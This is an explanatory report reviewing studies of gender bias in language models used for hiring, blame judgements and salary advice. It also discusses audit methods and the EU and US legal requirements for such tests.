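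*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, attributes the mixed evidence partly to studies that test only one condition and rarely check whether their method can detect bias. A finding of no gap is informative only if the test could have detected one. One way to check is to tell the model to favour one sex and see whether the scores change. The PNAS study passes this check, because its scores changed by more than 20 per cent when the researchers asked the models to favour women.

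These results also go out of date quickly. An and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, and Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 gave different results on pay although the same company released them within months of each other. An employer needs to test the version it uses, with its own instructions and adverts, and test again when any of these changes.

### Assertive wording in job adverts

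Two of the tests relate to assertiveness in the job rather than in the candidate. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi examined which words in a job advert made Llama-3.1 more likely to choose a man over a woman. The model recommended men more often when adverts mentioned aggression, supervision, money or power, and women more often when they mentioned empathy or motivating others. The words in an advert explained nearly half of the variation in how likely the model was to choose the woman.

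These adverts were real, so their wording varied with the occupation. An advert that mentions aggression may be for a sales job, so the model may have been responding to the occupation rather than to the wording.

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 40 job adverts, some with assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and others with communal words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". They had six small open models act as a recruiter and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles differed only in their stated sex.

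Adverts with assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and communal wording partly reversed this. The effect was 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. It rose to 0.45 after Kitahara and Yamaguchi adjusted for some models giving higher scores than others. They traced the effect mainly to the explicit label giving the candidate's sex. An employer could reduce it by leaving that label out, although a model can often infer sex from the rest of an application.

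The main comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because the job titles changed too. The assertive adverts were for posts such as regional director, and the communal ones were for posts such as patient care coordinator. The models might have made the same distinction from the titles alone.

More importantly, none of the candidates in this experiment behaved assertively. A model might rate a woman as poorly suited to a competitive job when her application doesn't describe her character. Once her application showed that she was competitive, the same model might raise her score if it had learned a descriptive stereotype, or lower it if it had learned a prescriptive one. Changing the advert cannot show which kind of stereotype the model has learned.

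### Testing assertive candidates

The hiring tests described here changed the applicant's sex, and in some cases the advert, but did not separately vary how assertively the applicant behaved, so they cannot show whether a language model penalises assertive women more than assertive men.

A direct test would need four versions of each application, one for each combination of sex and assertiveness. All four would have to describe the same achievements, so that an assertive version such as "I led the project and outperformed every colleague" is not compared with one in which the applicant achieved less.

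Such an experiment would be much easier to run on models than on employers. A similar test of employers might need about 11,000 applications, and An and colleagues had models score more than thirty times that many CVs. But the researcher would still need many different applications, because asking a model about the same CV 10,000 times would show only how it treats that CV.

The test should also include more than confident phrases in a CV, because a CV seldom contains the direct demands that human raters penalised most clearly. In an interview transcript, the candidate could interrupt, criticise or ask for more money. The model should rate competence, likeability and suitability for the job separately, since human raters did not penalise dominant women equally on all three.

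The closest evidence comes from outside hiring. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each account four times, varying whether the narrator and the other person were men or women. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

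Changing someone's sex altered 5 to 19 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model, and most of the changes favoured women. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds that the model would blame the narrator by 9 to 52 per cent. Making the other person a woman had a larger effect, multiplying those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

In one account, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused a male narrator when the partner was a man, but three of them blamed him when the partner was a woman. Refusing is a way of pressing one's own interests, so this example shows that a model's judgement of the same assertive behaviour can depend on the other person's sex. A workplace test that varied only the candidate's sex would miss this effect. For instance, a model assessing an interview transcript might judge a man more harshly for overruling a female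 colleague than for overruling a male one.

The overall results are evidence against the idea that models always judge women more severely for the same conduct. But the results do not separate the accounts by how assertive the narrator was, and a model that is lenient towards women on average could still be less lenient towards assertive women. Family and relationship disputes also involve different expectations from job interviews.

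### Salary advice

Language models also advise people on how assertively to negotiate. In October 2026, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) covered a study in which researchers from Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses about pay. They found that the same job candidate got very different salary advice depending on the candidate's sex, and Scripps News warned that this could leave American women worse off. *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice* (Broderick, 2026) reports the same study.

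Advice to ask for less can lower a woman's pay even if the employer treats men and women identically. She may never find out, because she doesn't see the advice a man would have received.

A model might suggest that a woman ask for a lower salary because women in its training text tend to ask for less, or because the text includes warnings that employers react badly to women who negotiate. The advice would be prudent if employers did punish her for asking for more, but otherwise it could cost her money. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also asking the model to predict how the employer would react to each request.

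### What the law requires of such tests

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. As Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain, companies that provide these systems must document how they manage risks, check their data, be open about how the system works and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

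Human reviewers may not catch much of the bias in an AI's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from simulated AI that favoured some races. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, even when the AI was moderately biased.

In the United States, Title VII forbids sex discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program does the screening, but it does not require every employer to test its software before using it. Some local rules go further, such as New York City's requirement that employers using certain automated hiring tools have the tools independently audited for bias each year. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend testing models against the four-fifths rule before using them, although federal agencies have moved to abandon the guidelines that contain it.

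An audit that pools too many jobs can satisfy a rule and still miss the bias. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of assessments on the hiring platform pymetrics. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities because they looked at the results in aggregate. When the researchers compared applicants for each position, they calculated that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if their rate had matched that of the most-selected group. Carrasco Farré recommends auditing each occupation separately for the same reason.

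Separate audits would still need a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule to catch the gaps in the PNAS study. Where women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen, their pass rate would be at least 80 per cent of the men's, and so meet the rule, if 24 per cent or more of the men passed.
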